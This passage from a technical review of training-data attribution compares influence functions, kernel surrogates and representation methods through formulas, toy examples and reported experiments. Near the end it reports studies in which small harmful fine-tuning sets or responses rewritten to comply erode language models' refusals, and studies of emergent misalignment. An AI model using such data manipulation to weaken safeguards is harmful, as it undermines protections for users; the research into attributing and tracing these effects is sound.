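Varying $\gamma$ gives even stronger evidence. The results appear to be for the coin-flip prompts, because the best LDS is again 0.54. Each prompt contained four examples, so the squared distance between two prompts was at most 8. With $\gamma = 10^{-5}$, the radial basis function is practically a straight line over these distances, so the surrogate is effectively additive. Its LDS was still 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary linear surrogate. Only 0.03 of the 0.11 interaction gap therefore requires a noticeably nonlinear kernel, and that is within the spread between runs.

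The kernel surrogate also had a lower residual error when Zhang and colleagues fitted it to as few as 20% of the subsets. Interactions usually take more data to learn than separate effects, so an advantage with so little data is more likely to come from the penalty.

### Do the settings resemble whole training tasks?

In modular arithmetic, the "tasks" are blocks of equations that all use the same operation. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on equations modulo 97, using either $a + b$ or $a^2 + ab + b^2$. They divided the range of each number into five intervals, which gives 25 blocks. One block might contain all the sums in which $a$ is between 0 and 19 and $b$ is between 20 and 39. When a block is removed, the model still trains on the same operation in the other blocks.

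These blocks should nevertheless interact. Both operations are symmetric, so the block with $a$ from 0 to 19 and $b$ from 20 to 39 contains the same problems as its mirror image, with the numbers swapped. A model that learns this symmetry can do without either block, but not necessarily without both. But each subset contained about 90% of the blocks, so only about 1% of subsets lacked both blocks in a given pair. The surrogates therefore had few examples from which to learn this kind of redundancy, and smaller subsets might have produced a larger interaction gap.

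The prompt experiments involve no training. Zhang and colleagues put four worked examples into the prompt of Qwen3-8B and measured its loss on new questions. The coin-flip questions ask whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. Choosing different examples changes the prompt but not the model's parameters, so the usual derivation of influence functions doesn't apply. The experiments are useful for testing surrogates on a function of subsets that takes little compute to evaluate, but the low scores of 0.16 and 0.05 are weak evidence about how influence functions work for training tasks.

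For prompts, GradEx instead approximates the output as linear in the prompt's embedding, the numerical form in which the model receives the text, so there are no new parameters to fit. The surrogates ignore the order of the examples. To check how much order matters, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the examples and found that the loss had a standard deviation of about 11% of its average. With 500 candidate examples instead of 50, the results held up, and the kernel surrogate's LDS was 0.31 for film reviews and 0.53 for coin flips.

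The robot experiment comes closest to a test on whole training tasks. Meta-World's MT10 benchmark has ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, including opening a door and pushing a button. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train on subsets of seven tasks. Influence functions did well here, with an LDS of 0.71, and the linear surrogate reached 0.76.

The choice of outcome may explain why additive methods worked so well. The main text defines the outcome as the average reward over all ten tasks, although the appendix refers to the reward on each task. Training on a task probably raises the reward on that task most, so the average would be close to a sum of separate effects even if training on one task had complicated effects on the others. Predicting how the other tasks affect a single target task would be a harder test.

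### When curvature is high

In the curvature experiment described earlier, which used the quadratic task, the linear surrogate's LDS fell to 0.01 under ordinary SGD but stayed fairly steady with two methods that favour flatter minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for the worst nearby point and uses the gradient there. Noise stability optimisation averages the gradients at $W + U$ and $W - U$, where $U$ is a small random change with variance $\sigma^2$ in each parameter. This is roughly equivalent to adding

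$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

to the training loss, where $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the trace of the Hessian.

Zhang and colleagues report that the kernel surrogate remained robust under all three training methods. This makes it less likely that the linear surrogate failed under SGD because the results had become too noisy to predict, since noise between seeds would have hurt both surrogates. Nonlinearity is a better explanation, though the evidence is again limited by having only ten unseen subsets.

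Redundant blocks could be part of the cause. Once the model has learned that the numbers can be swapped, removing one block may hardly matter if its mirror image remains. The effects of removing individual blocks would then shrink, and most of the remaining variation would come from combinations of missing blocks. Heidari and colleagues saw a similar shift towards redundancy in their arithmetic experiment, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test for it in theirs.

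The experiment also shows that the interaction gap for a given set of tasks can depend on the optimizer and on when training stops. In the main comparison, the linear surrogate had an LDS of 0.44 on the quadratic task, just 0.08 below the kernel surrogate. Under SGD, it ended up with almost no predictive value.

### Later experiments with kernel surrogates

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution*, extended the method to examples that combine several kinds of data. One benchmark involves predicting traffic accidents in six US states from satellite images and tables of road data. The other has six tasks with different combinations of text, sound, images and other data. They removed parts of examples, such as the image for one stretch of road, rather than whole tasks.

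Their kernel multiplies two measures of similarity, one for which examples are present and one for which parts of the shared examples remain. Averaged over the 12 settings, the LDS was 0.17 for influence functions, 0.42 for linear surrogates and 0.62 for the structured kernel. The interaction gap of 0.20 is much larger than in the original experiments and close to the estimation gap of 0.26. In the three states where the researchers also tried an ordinary kernel, the structured kernel's LDS was 9.6% higher, so most of its advantage over the linear surrogate probably doesn't depend on the structure. Two of the researchers also worked on KernelSM, so this isn't an independent replication.

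Heidari and colleagues provide more independent evidence. They didn't rerun the original experiments, but they compared linear surrogates with the same kind of kernel in several settings. In one, they divided a collection of news articles into ten groups and trained a simple text classifier on subsets of them. The classifier gives the same result every time, so there is no noise from random seeds. The table gives the squared prediction error on new subsets as a share of the variance:

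| Subsets used | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 512 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The linear surrogate hardly improves with more data, as expected if interactions cause most of its error. It seems that any additive model would miss almost half of the variation here. By contrast, the kernel brought almost no benefit for a classifier of human activity based on motion-sensor data, where the errors with 512 subsets were 0.41 and 0.38.

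They also used coin-flip prompts with four examples chosen from 500, with a smaller Qwen model. This is the closest match to one of the original experiments. The kernel surrogate's prediction error was 1% lower than the linear surrogate's when they fitted both to 400 subsets, and 9% lower with 800. For prompts containing school mathematics problems, it was 12% lower with 400 subsets and 7% lower with 800. These improvements are modest and come from only two seeds.

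A kernel surrogate can also miss interactions, and the interaction gap then underestimates how much is lost to linearity. On the 24-group task described earlier, the kernel left 26% of the variance unexplained after 1,024 subsets, compared with 67% for the linear surrogate. A method from the same paper, which represents interactions as products of simple functions, left only 7–9%. It suited this task because the groups had been built around a few simple combinations. A narrow interaction gap therefore doesn't rule out nonlinearity, though a wide one is good evidence of it if the linear surrogate was fitted with enough data and a suitable penalty.

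Heidari and colleagues also compared the surrogates' estimates with leave-one-out effects, as readers might expect from the KernelSM abstract. They trained a classifier on the internal representations of a Qwen model, using ten groups of examples, three of which had reversed labels. The kernel surrogate's average error was 0.009, compared with 0.310 for the linear surrogate. The test favours the kernel because the surrogates were fitted to half of all 1,024 subsets of the groups, and because linear coefficients estimate average effects rather than leave-one-out effects. Still, it shows that a kernel surrogate can recover leave-one-out effects that a linear one estimates badly.

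### Choosing tasks

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to choose data. For the prompts, they picked the four examples with the best scores. For the robot tasks, they trained each target together with the three tasks that scored best for it. Lower losses and higher rewards are better.

| Method | Film-review loss | Coin-flip loss | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 1.62 ± 1.33 | 16.3 ± 1.4 |
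| TracIn | 0.25 ± 0.40 | 0.54 ± 0.68 | 16.0 ± 2.3 |
| TRAK | 0.32 ± 0.48 | 0.72 ± 0.87 | 15.8 ± 4.5 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 13.1 ± 4.3 |
| Kernel surrogate | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 18.8 ± 5.6 |

The kernel surrogate had the best average every time, but the spreads are large. The reported 40% improvement for prompts is the average of a 20% lower loss on film reviews and a 60% lower loss on coin flips. On coin flips, the difference and the standard deviation were both 0.03. For the robot tasks, the reward was 2.5 higher than with influence functions, which is less than half the kernel surrogate's standard deviation. That is a 15% improvement, although the abstract's wording suggests 40% there as well.

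The linear surrogate had the worst reward on the robot tasks, although it predicted results for task subsets better than influence functions did. These findings can differ because the LDS measures accuracy over random subsets of seven tasks, while the selection experiment depends on identifying the top three tasks for each target. The kernel surrogate's better results are hard to attribute to interactions between tasks, because averaging its predictions into one score per task removes those interactions from the ranking.

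Using interactions requires comparing whole subsets. Heidari and colleagues did this with 12 groups of data for a task that required composing three relations. When they ranked sets of four groups by the kernel surrogate's direct predictions, the top set always contained everything the model needed. When they calculated a Shapley value for each group from the same fitted surrogates and took the top three, only 20% of the sets were complete. Choosing three groups is harder than choosing four, but part of the drop probably comes from scoring each group separately. Two groups that teach the same relation can both have high scores, and choosing both may leave no room for a group that teaches a missing one.

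## Whether effects add up when whole groups are removed

Lee and colleagues' attribution scores predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data well, but did not predict that removing every worked example would leave the model unable to solve any test problem. Removing a task removes a large group of examples, but the task's score is a sum of slopes for tiny changes in their weights. Even exact leave-one-out effects can fail to predict the effect of removing a group, and *Under the Influence* lists this among the reasons to doubt them as a target.

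### Redundancy and curvature

Adding up the effects of removing single examples can give the wrong answer for a group when the examples are redundant. If many examples contain the same information, removing any one has little effect, but removing all of them hurts the model. The sum can also be wrong because of curvature. Every example contributes to the Hessian, so removing many of them changes a matrix that the influence formula treats as fixed.

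Suppose a café's model learns one price for tea and one for coffee from 30 receipts. The ten tea receipts are all at 3. Of the 20 coffee receipts, ten are at 2 and ten are at 4. Training minimises half the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty, 0.05 times the square of each price. The model learns prices of 2.97 for tea and 2.99 for coffee. The table shows how removing a group of receipts for one drink changes the learned price of that drink.

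| Receipts removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of ten single removals | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teas at 3 | −0.029 | −0.033 | −2.970 |
| Ten coffees at 4 | −0.505 | −0.531 | −1.005 |

The tea receipts are redundant. Removing one hardly changes the price because the other nine give the same price, but removing all ten leaves only the penalty, and the price falls to zero. The coffee receipts show the effect of curvature. Each one noticeably raises the price, so none looks useless. But removing ten of the 20 cuts the curvature for the coffee price from 20.1 to 10.1, so the same pull moves the price about twice as far.

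These errors can reverse a ranking. When the bill is for one tea and one coffee, removing the tea receipts changes it three times as much as removing the coffee receipts does, but the influence estimates make the coffee receipts look 17 times as important as the tea receipts.

For least squares, the exact answer is simple. Let $g_S$ be the summed gradient of the removed group, $H$ the Hessian of the summed loss, and $H_S$ the group's part of it. Influence functions estimate that the parameters move by $H^{-1}g_S$. Retraining moves them by

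$$(H - H_S)^{-1}g_S = (I + M + M^2 + \dots)\,H^{-1}g_S, \qquad M = H^{-1}H_S.$$

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that influence functions keep only the first term of this series. $M$ is the group's share of the curvature, which is 0.99 for the tea receipts and 0.50 for the coffee receipts. The full series multiplies the influence estimate by 101 for tea and by 2 for coffee. In least squares, both failures therefore come from dropping the later terms, and redundancy is the extreme case in which a group supplies nearly all the curvature in some direction.

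Hu and colleagues also give a formula for identical copies. An example's leverage, $h$, is its own share of the curvature. Removing all $c$ copies of an example has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one copy. This ratio is always greater than $c$, and it has no upper limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. For the tea receipts it is 910, or 91 times what addition predicts.

### Good rankings, underestimated effects

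Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to find groups of real training examples whose individual effects don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group. They trained regularised logistic regression models on five datasets, including spam emails, handwritten digits and hospital readmissions. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, then retrained the model without each group. Some groups were random, but most contained examples with something in common, such as similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test point.

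The scores ranked the groups very well, with a Spearman correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 for predicted and actual effects, whether the outcome was a test prediction, the test loss or the loss on the removed examples. The predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small. The main exception was groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

The range of group sizes probably made their effects easier to rank. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, so a method could rank many of them correctly by size alone. Ranking seven tasks of equal size would be harder.

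However, group size can't explain all of the success. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the number of examples a worker had contributed didn't predict that worker's influence, yet the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a worker's examples was still between 0.77 and 0.86. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, where each group contained the examples labelled by one simple program, the predicted effects ranked the groups in exactly the right order. A program's influence depended on how many examples it labelled but not on how accurate its labels were, partly because each program assigned only one of the two labels, so removing its examples changed the balance between them. A large score can therefore be an accurate estimate of a group's effect but a poor guide to the quality of its data.

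Koh and colleagues explain the underestimates by comparing influence functions with a single step of Newton's method. The Newton step also starts at the trained parameters but uses the Hessian of the remaining data, as in the exact formula above. For logistic regression it isn't exact, but it came very close to retraining on most of the datasets. Most of the error in the influence estimates therefore comes from using the full-data Hessian. When each example's loss is convex, removing data can only reduce the curvature. The full-data Hessian then overstates the curvature, so the estimated change in the parameters is too small.

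This doesn't guarantee an underestimate for every group and target. Koh and colleagues prove that influence underestimates the effect, up to small error terms, on the loss on the removed examples, and on a test prediction when the removed examples are copies of a single example. For other groups, they construct cases in which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. Even when each group consists of copies, influence can rank the groups incorrectly, because the size of the error depends on how much similar data remains. They leave open why the rankings are so good on real data.

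### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer a partial answer. Their method calculates a separate Newton step for removing each example, then adds up the results. In logistic regression, this only requires dividing each example's influence estimate by $1 - h_i$, where

$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ contains the example's features, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. Leverages are usually tiny when there are far more examples than parameters, so the correction matters most for models with many parameters.

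The tests covered five classification tasks involving images, emails and sounds, with 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. Between 0.1% and 5% of the data was removed. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled estimates were usually close to the results of retraining.

If every example has about the same leverage, rescaling multiplies all the estimates by about the same number. The ordinary scores then rank groups correctly, even though the predicted effects are too small. But when Rubinstein and Hopkins used images of cats and dogs, the error depended on how they chose the groups. Ordinary influence functions ranked the groups incorrectly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

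Rescaling accounts for the curvature that each example contributes, but not for overlap between examples. In the café example, it gives exactly the sums of single removals in the table, −0.033 and −0.531, so it barely improves on ordinary influence functions. The theorem behind the method assumes that the gradients and curvatures of different examples point in nearly unrelated directions. In a simplified setting with $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, the method stays accurate while the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt d$. For a dataset the size of the cats and dogs one, $n/\sqrt d$ is about 210 examples, or 2% of the data, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A training task often makes up more than 2% of its dataset, and its examples tend to resemble one another.

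### Second-order group influence

Another option is to keep the second term of the series. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive a version in which the weights of the remaining examples rise as the group's weight falls, so the total stays the same. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples removed, $v$ the ordinary influence estimate of how the parameters move, $\bar H$ the average Hessian over all the data, and $\bar H_S$ the average over the group. The new estimate is

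$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}\Big[(1-2\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,\bar H^{-1}\bar H_S\,v\Big].$$

For the 20 coffee receipts alone, without the penalty, this gives the correct change of −1. But one extra term can't correct the estimate when redundancy is strong. For the tea receipts, keeping the first two terms of the original series moves the estimate only from −0.029 to −0.059, while the true change is −2.970.

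Basu and colleagues tested their formula with logistic regression on synthetic data and handwritten digits, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the examples. For small random groups, it differed little from ordinary influence functions. When they removed more than 36% of the digits at random, its Pearson correlation with retraining was almost always over 40% higher than that of ordinary influence functions. For groups of digits from a single class, the improvement was at least 15% at every size. These tests mostly measured effects on a single misclassified test point. On a small neural network, both methods underestimated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with retraining.

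Heo and colleagues' pairwise term, which an earlier section applied to three tasks, corrects a different error. It doesn't change the estimated parameter shift, so it can't fix the estimate in the tea example. If the target is the squared-error loss on a tea bill of 3, the method predicts a rise of 0.0013 when the tea receipts are removed, but the actual rise is 4.5.

The pairwise term did much better on real data. Heo and colleagues compared it with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, using groups of similar examples. Ordinary influence functions ranked the groups well on handwritten digits, but their Spearman correlation was near zero on the harder combinations, so the good rankings in logistic regression don't carry over reliably to neural networks. The pairwise term raised the correlation every time, by as much as 0.67. The formula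 from Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and combining the two corrections either made little difference or made the rankings worse.

For logistic regression with two classes, the interaction between examples $a$ and $b$ has a simple form:

$$(\hat y_a - y_a)(\hat y_b - y_b)\,\langle x_a, x_b\rangle_*.$$

The first two factors are the prediction errors, and the last measures how similar the examples are in the directions that affect the target. Similar examples overlap if they have the same label, because their errors have the same sign. If their labels differ, they complement each other, because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

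Heo and colleagues also used the pairwise term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. For each of seven tests, they picked 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000. Choosing the examples with the best individual influence scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random choice. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. On school mathematics problems, the three results were 19.4, 46.8 and 52.7, in the same order. The two influence methods differed only in the pairwise term, so this is good evidence that ignoring interactions substantially lowered the results. But the experiment added examples instead of removing them, and it didn't check whether the predicted sizes of the effects were accurate.

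### Finding the most influential group

Researchers often look for the group whose removal would change a prediction most by taking the examples with the highest influence scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail in linear regression, even when the group contains only one example. Influence functions underestimate the effects of high-leverage outliers the most, so they may rank the example with the largest effect too low. This can happen even when predicted and actual effects are highly correlated across all examples.

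Dividing by $1 - h$ gives the exact effect of each single removal in linear regression, but the two examples with the largest individual effects may not be the most influential pair. Two similar examples with modest individual effects can have a larger effect together, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. In cancellation, removing either of two examples raises the prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing one.

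They recommend removing the top example, updating the scores of the rest, and repeating. This adaptive search worked better on linear regression, classification and neural networks, but updating the scores takes more computation, and the method is meant for groups that are a very small part of the dataset. Basu and colleagues instead searched for the group with the largest second-order estimate, using groups of between 10% and 30% of a synthetic dataset. The groups they found had higher estimates than groups chosen by top individual scores. However, they measured success with the same second-order estimate and not by retraining, so the result shows only that the search finds groups with high estimates.

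### An exponentially large error

Saunshi and colleagues describe a simple case in which the error from adding effects grows exponentially with the size of the group. Suppose a classifier recognises a rare bird only if its training set contains more than half of a set of related photographs, each included with probability 0.9. The table compares the average effects of removing photographs one at a time with the effect of removing all of them. The outcome is the probability that the classifier recognises the bird.

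| Related photographs | Sum of single effects | Effect of removing all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.999 | 27 |
| 19 | 0.00032 | 1.000 | 3,100 |
| 29 | 0.0000024 | 1.000 | 420,000 |

Removing one photograph matters only if exactly half of the others are present, which becomes extremely unlikely as the set grows. The lower bound in Saunshi and colleagues' lemma exceeds these ratios, so the bound can't hold when the removed group is the whole set, but the growth is still exponential.

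They also give a general formula for the error. With the coefficients $\beta_k$ of the best linear surrogate and the interaction weights $c_B$ defined earlier, removing a group $A$ from a random subset changes the outcome on average by

$$p\sum_{k \in A}\beta_k \;-\; \sum_{B \subseteq A,\ |B| \ge 2}(-1)^{|B|}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{|B|/2} c_B.$$

This is the outcome with the group minus the outcome without it. The first sum is what a linear surrogate predicts. The second sum can be large even if every interaction is small, because at $p = 0.9$ the formula multiplies an interaction among ten examples by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A linear surrogate can therefore fit random subsets very well and still badly mispredict the effect of removing a whole group.

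Yet additive predictions often work in practice. Measuring margins helps, because they don't level off as probabilities do. If the log-odds of recognising the bird rise linearly with the share of photographs included, the effects on the log-odds add up exactly. Noise stability also favours additive predictions, but it is only weak evidence that they will hold when a whole task is removed, because a random change almost never removes every example of one kind.

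Heidari and colleagues tested joint removal on their problem with 24 training groups. They fitted surrogates to random subsets, then used them to predict the effect of removing either one group or every group that supplied a needed relation. With 1,024 subsets, one version of their interaction-aware method predicted the joint removals best among ten types of surrogate, but a different version had the lowest average error on single removals.

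Identifying which groups interact also requires enough training runs. In a smaller problem with 12 groups, the goal was to find sets of three that worked only together. With 160 new training results, the paper's method had an average precision (1 is perfect) of 0.78 with one seed and 0.75 with another, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for a polynomial surrogate with terms for every pair and triple. With 64 results or fewer, the polynomial did better.

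## Whether the scores find and choose the right data for language models

Retraining a large language model on hundreds of subsets takes more compute than most researchers have, so they often test influence scores in two more practical ways. They check whether the top-ranked training examples are the ones that taught the model a fact or behaviour, or whether training on the top-ranked examples produces a better model.

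### Recovering the sentences that taught a rule or a fact

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues designed a test of the first kind for *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They picked a grammatical feature or a set of facts and trained two models, one with the training sentences that contained it and one with those sentences filtered out. They then took the questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence scores ranked the filtered-out sentences near the top.

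The models were two sizes of GPT-2, trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces). Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The table shows accuracy after training on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

| Feature | Correct / incorrect sentence | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
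| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Negative polarity words | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |

Filtering brought the first three abilities down to about chance or below. It hardly affected the fourth, probably because the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences and the rule is easy to learn.

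Facts were harder to remove. The researchers used facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and kept only those whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They removed every sentence with both names and, for less common names, every sentence with either one. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia. The first model lost 52 facts after filtering but gained 30. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that it gained facts because removing a name also removes a wrong answer to other questions. If the gains instead came from chance differences between the two training runs, many of the losses probably did too, and there is no right source to find for those facts.

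The study compared gradient similarity and K-FAC with TrackStar, a method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). TrackStar compresses the gradients, estimates curvature from how they vary together, and rescales every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate the ranking. The 2024 paper used it to search all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters.

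For each question, Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that came from the filtered set. BM25 is a standard text-search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.

| Feature | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
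|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| Negative polarity words | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
| Question word order | 37% | 15% | 50% | About the same as K-FAC |
| Reflexive pronouns | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

For facts, TrackStar did best, but no method scored above 35% on the openly licensed text or 26% on Wikipedia. These scores are still far better than chance. Filtering out sentences about any of the facts removed about 1% of the total, so ten random sentences would almost never include one about a given fact.

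BM25 is perfect on reflexive pronouns because the removed sentences all contain words like "himself". But the comparison on facts is unfair to BM25. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so a sentence that never mentions Paris can rank as high as one that states the fact. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer alone. In the earlier TrackStar experiments, BM25 was also better at finding passages that state a fact.

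Most users also can't subtract the incorrect answer, because to learn why a model wrote a sentence, they would have to know which wrong sentence to compare it with. Without the subtraction, K-FAC found far fewer of the filtered sentences for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity words.

Many of the "wrong" results were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". *Under the Influence* describes a parallel study of 15 grammatical features, in which Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. The precision figures may therefore understate how well the scores find causes.

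That excuse is weaker for facts. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth had no finite verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling of gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### Why gradients overlook a well-learned fact

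Yu and colleagues, whose invented facts showed TRAK and EK-FAC getting worse as more documents taught the same fact, found a likely cause in the loss itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of a training document. Then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The left side is the gradient of the usual training loss, and the right side contains the gradient of the log-odds. If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor $1-p$ makes the token's loss gradient one hundredth the size of its log-odds gradient. Once the model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient. Averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further.

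The remedy was to use the log-odds gradient and average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of decoys worded like the questions, a plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Keeping only each document's top ten tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. BM25 had already done well because each invented fact contained a distinctive name.

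If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one of them makes almost no difference, so a score near zero from the original method can be a good estimate of that document's leave-one-out effect, even though it is useless for finding the source. The log-odds version is no longer tied to the training loss, but it is better at finding sources. It also improved the results of a retraining test on a separate set of facts by a factor of up to 4.9.

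### Influence functions against the model's own representations

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the most pessimistic study of the subject. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. One training set of 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples was enough to make the models comply with about 90% of harmful requests. The researchers then checked whether the top-ranked training example for each harmful reply was harmful.

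With so few harmful examples, guessing would succeed 8% of the time. The best influence method succeeded 7% of the time on Llama and 21% on Mistral. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts, succeeded 98% and 96% of the time. Results were similar for ten types of grammatical transformation. The best influence scores matched 39% and 54% of the test examples to the right type, while representation similarity matched all of them. Every method did well on arithmetic problems.

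This test assumes that the most influential example is one of the same type, which representation similarity is almost certain to find. Li and colleagues therefore also retrained models on the selected examples, which is a more convincing test. The models did better with examples chosen by representation similarity on two of the three datasets and about equally well on the third, arithmetic.

The first of their three reasons for the failure is that the inverse Hessian does nothing useful. They argue that when $H$ has few nonzero eigenvalues, the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, which turns the influence function into a dot product of gradients. But the approximation holds only in directions where the curvature is small compared with the damping. Under the Gauss–Newton approximation, training gradients have no component in directions with zero curvature, so a low-rank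 Hessian doesn't make curvature irrelevant.

Still, their LiSSA scores gave nearly the same results as plain gradient similarity in most tests, so damping or early stopping probably did remove most of the curvature's effect in these experiments. This is evidence against the solvers they used, LiSSA and a faster approximation called DataInf, but they didn't test EK-FAC.

Their second reason, another form of the non-convergence gap, is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence and the influence scores became unstable as training went on.

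The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless fine-tuning hardly affected the model's safety, while the harmful fine-tuning destroyed it. This reason is the weakest of the three because an influence score also depends on the direction of the movement, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores.

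Representation similarity isn't a dependable replacement either. It did badly throughout the invented-fact experiments by Yu and colleagues. It seems to work best for identifying what kind of text an example is, and worst for distinguishing between texts of the same kind that state different facts.

### Attributing a concept instead of a reply

A model's reply contains much besides the behaviour that a researcher wants to explain. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the target of the calculation for this reason. Let $a$ be the model's activations at one layer, and let $v$ be a direction that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". In place of the loss on a reply, they use the strength of the concept, $f_v = v^\top a$. The influence of example $k$ is then proportional to

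$$-\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k,$$

where a positive score means that giving the example more weight strengthens the concept. (The paper's version leaves out the minus sign.)

The score reduces to $-v^\top \nabla_a \ell_k$ if we replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how the two texts' activations depend on shared parameters. This measures how strongly the example pushes the activations towards the concept. We can approximate it by comparing activations on the training answer with those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The crudest version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and measures only how strongly the concept is present in the training text.

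Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, 142 with the comparison of answers and 57 with the vector filter.

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of good and bad data, removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model grade how evil the retrained models were. Concept influence did best on all four datasets. The vector filter did well on malicious opinions and bad medical advice but sometimes failed completely on mathematics with deliberate mistakes, where the text doesn't look evil.

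The ranking of the methods changed on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a set of public conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, the best result of any method. The differences in the evil score are small, but the vector filter, which computes no gradients, did at least as well as the influence functions with a twentieth of the compute.

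### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, checked whether changing the weight of high-scoring examples has the predicted effect, and also tried rewriting them. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the training data by its influence on abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer. They then took the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses.

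Deleting and upweighting had weak effects that were sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as refusals to answer made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The table shows results on two safety tests, where higher is safer. The selected examples are those that should strengthen refusal, according to their scores. Without intervention, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench and 0.937 on WildGuard.

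| Intervention | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random | WildGuard, selected | WildGuard, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.924 | 0.935 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.514 | 0.677 |

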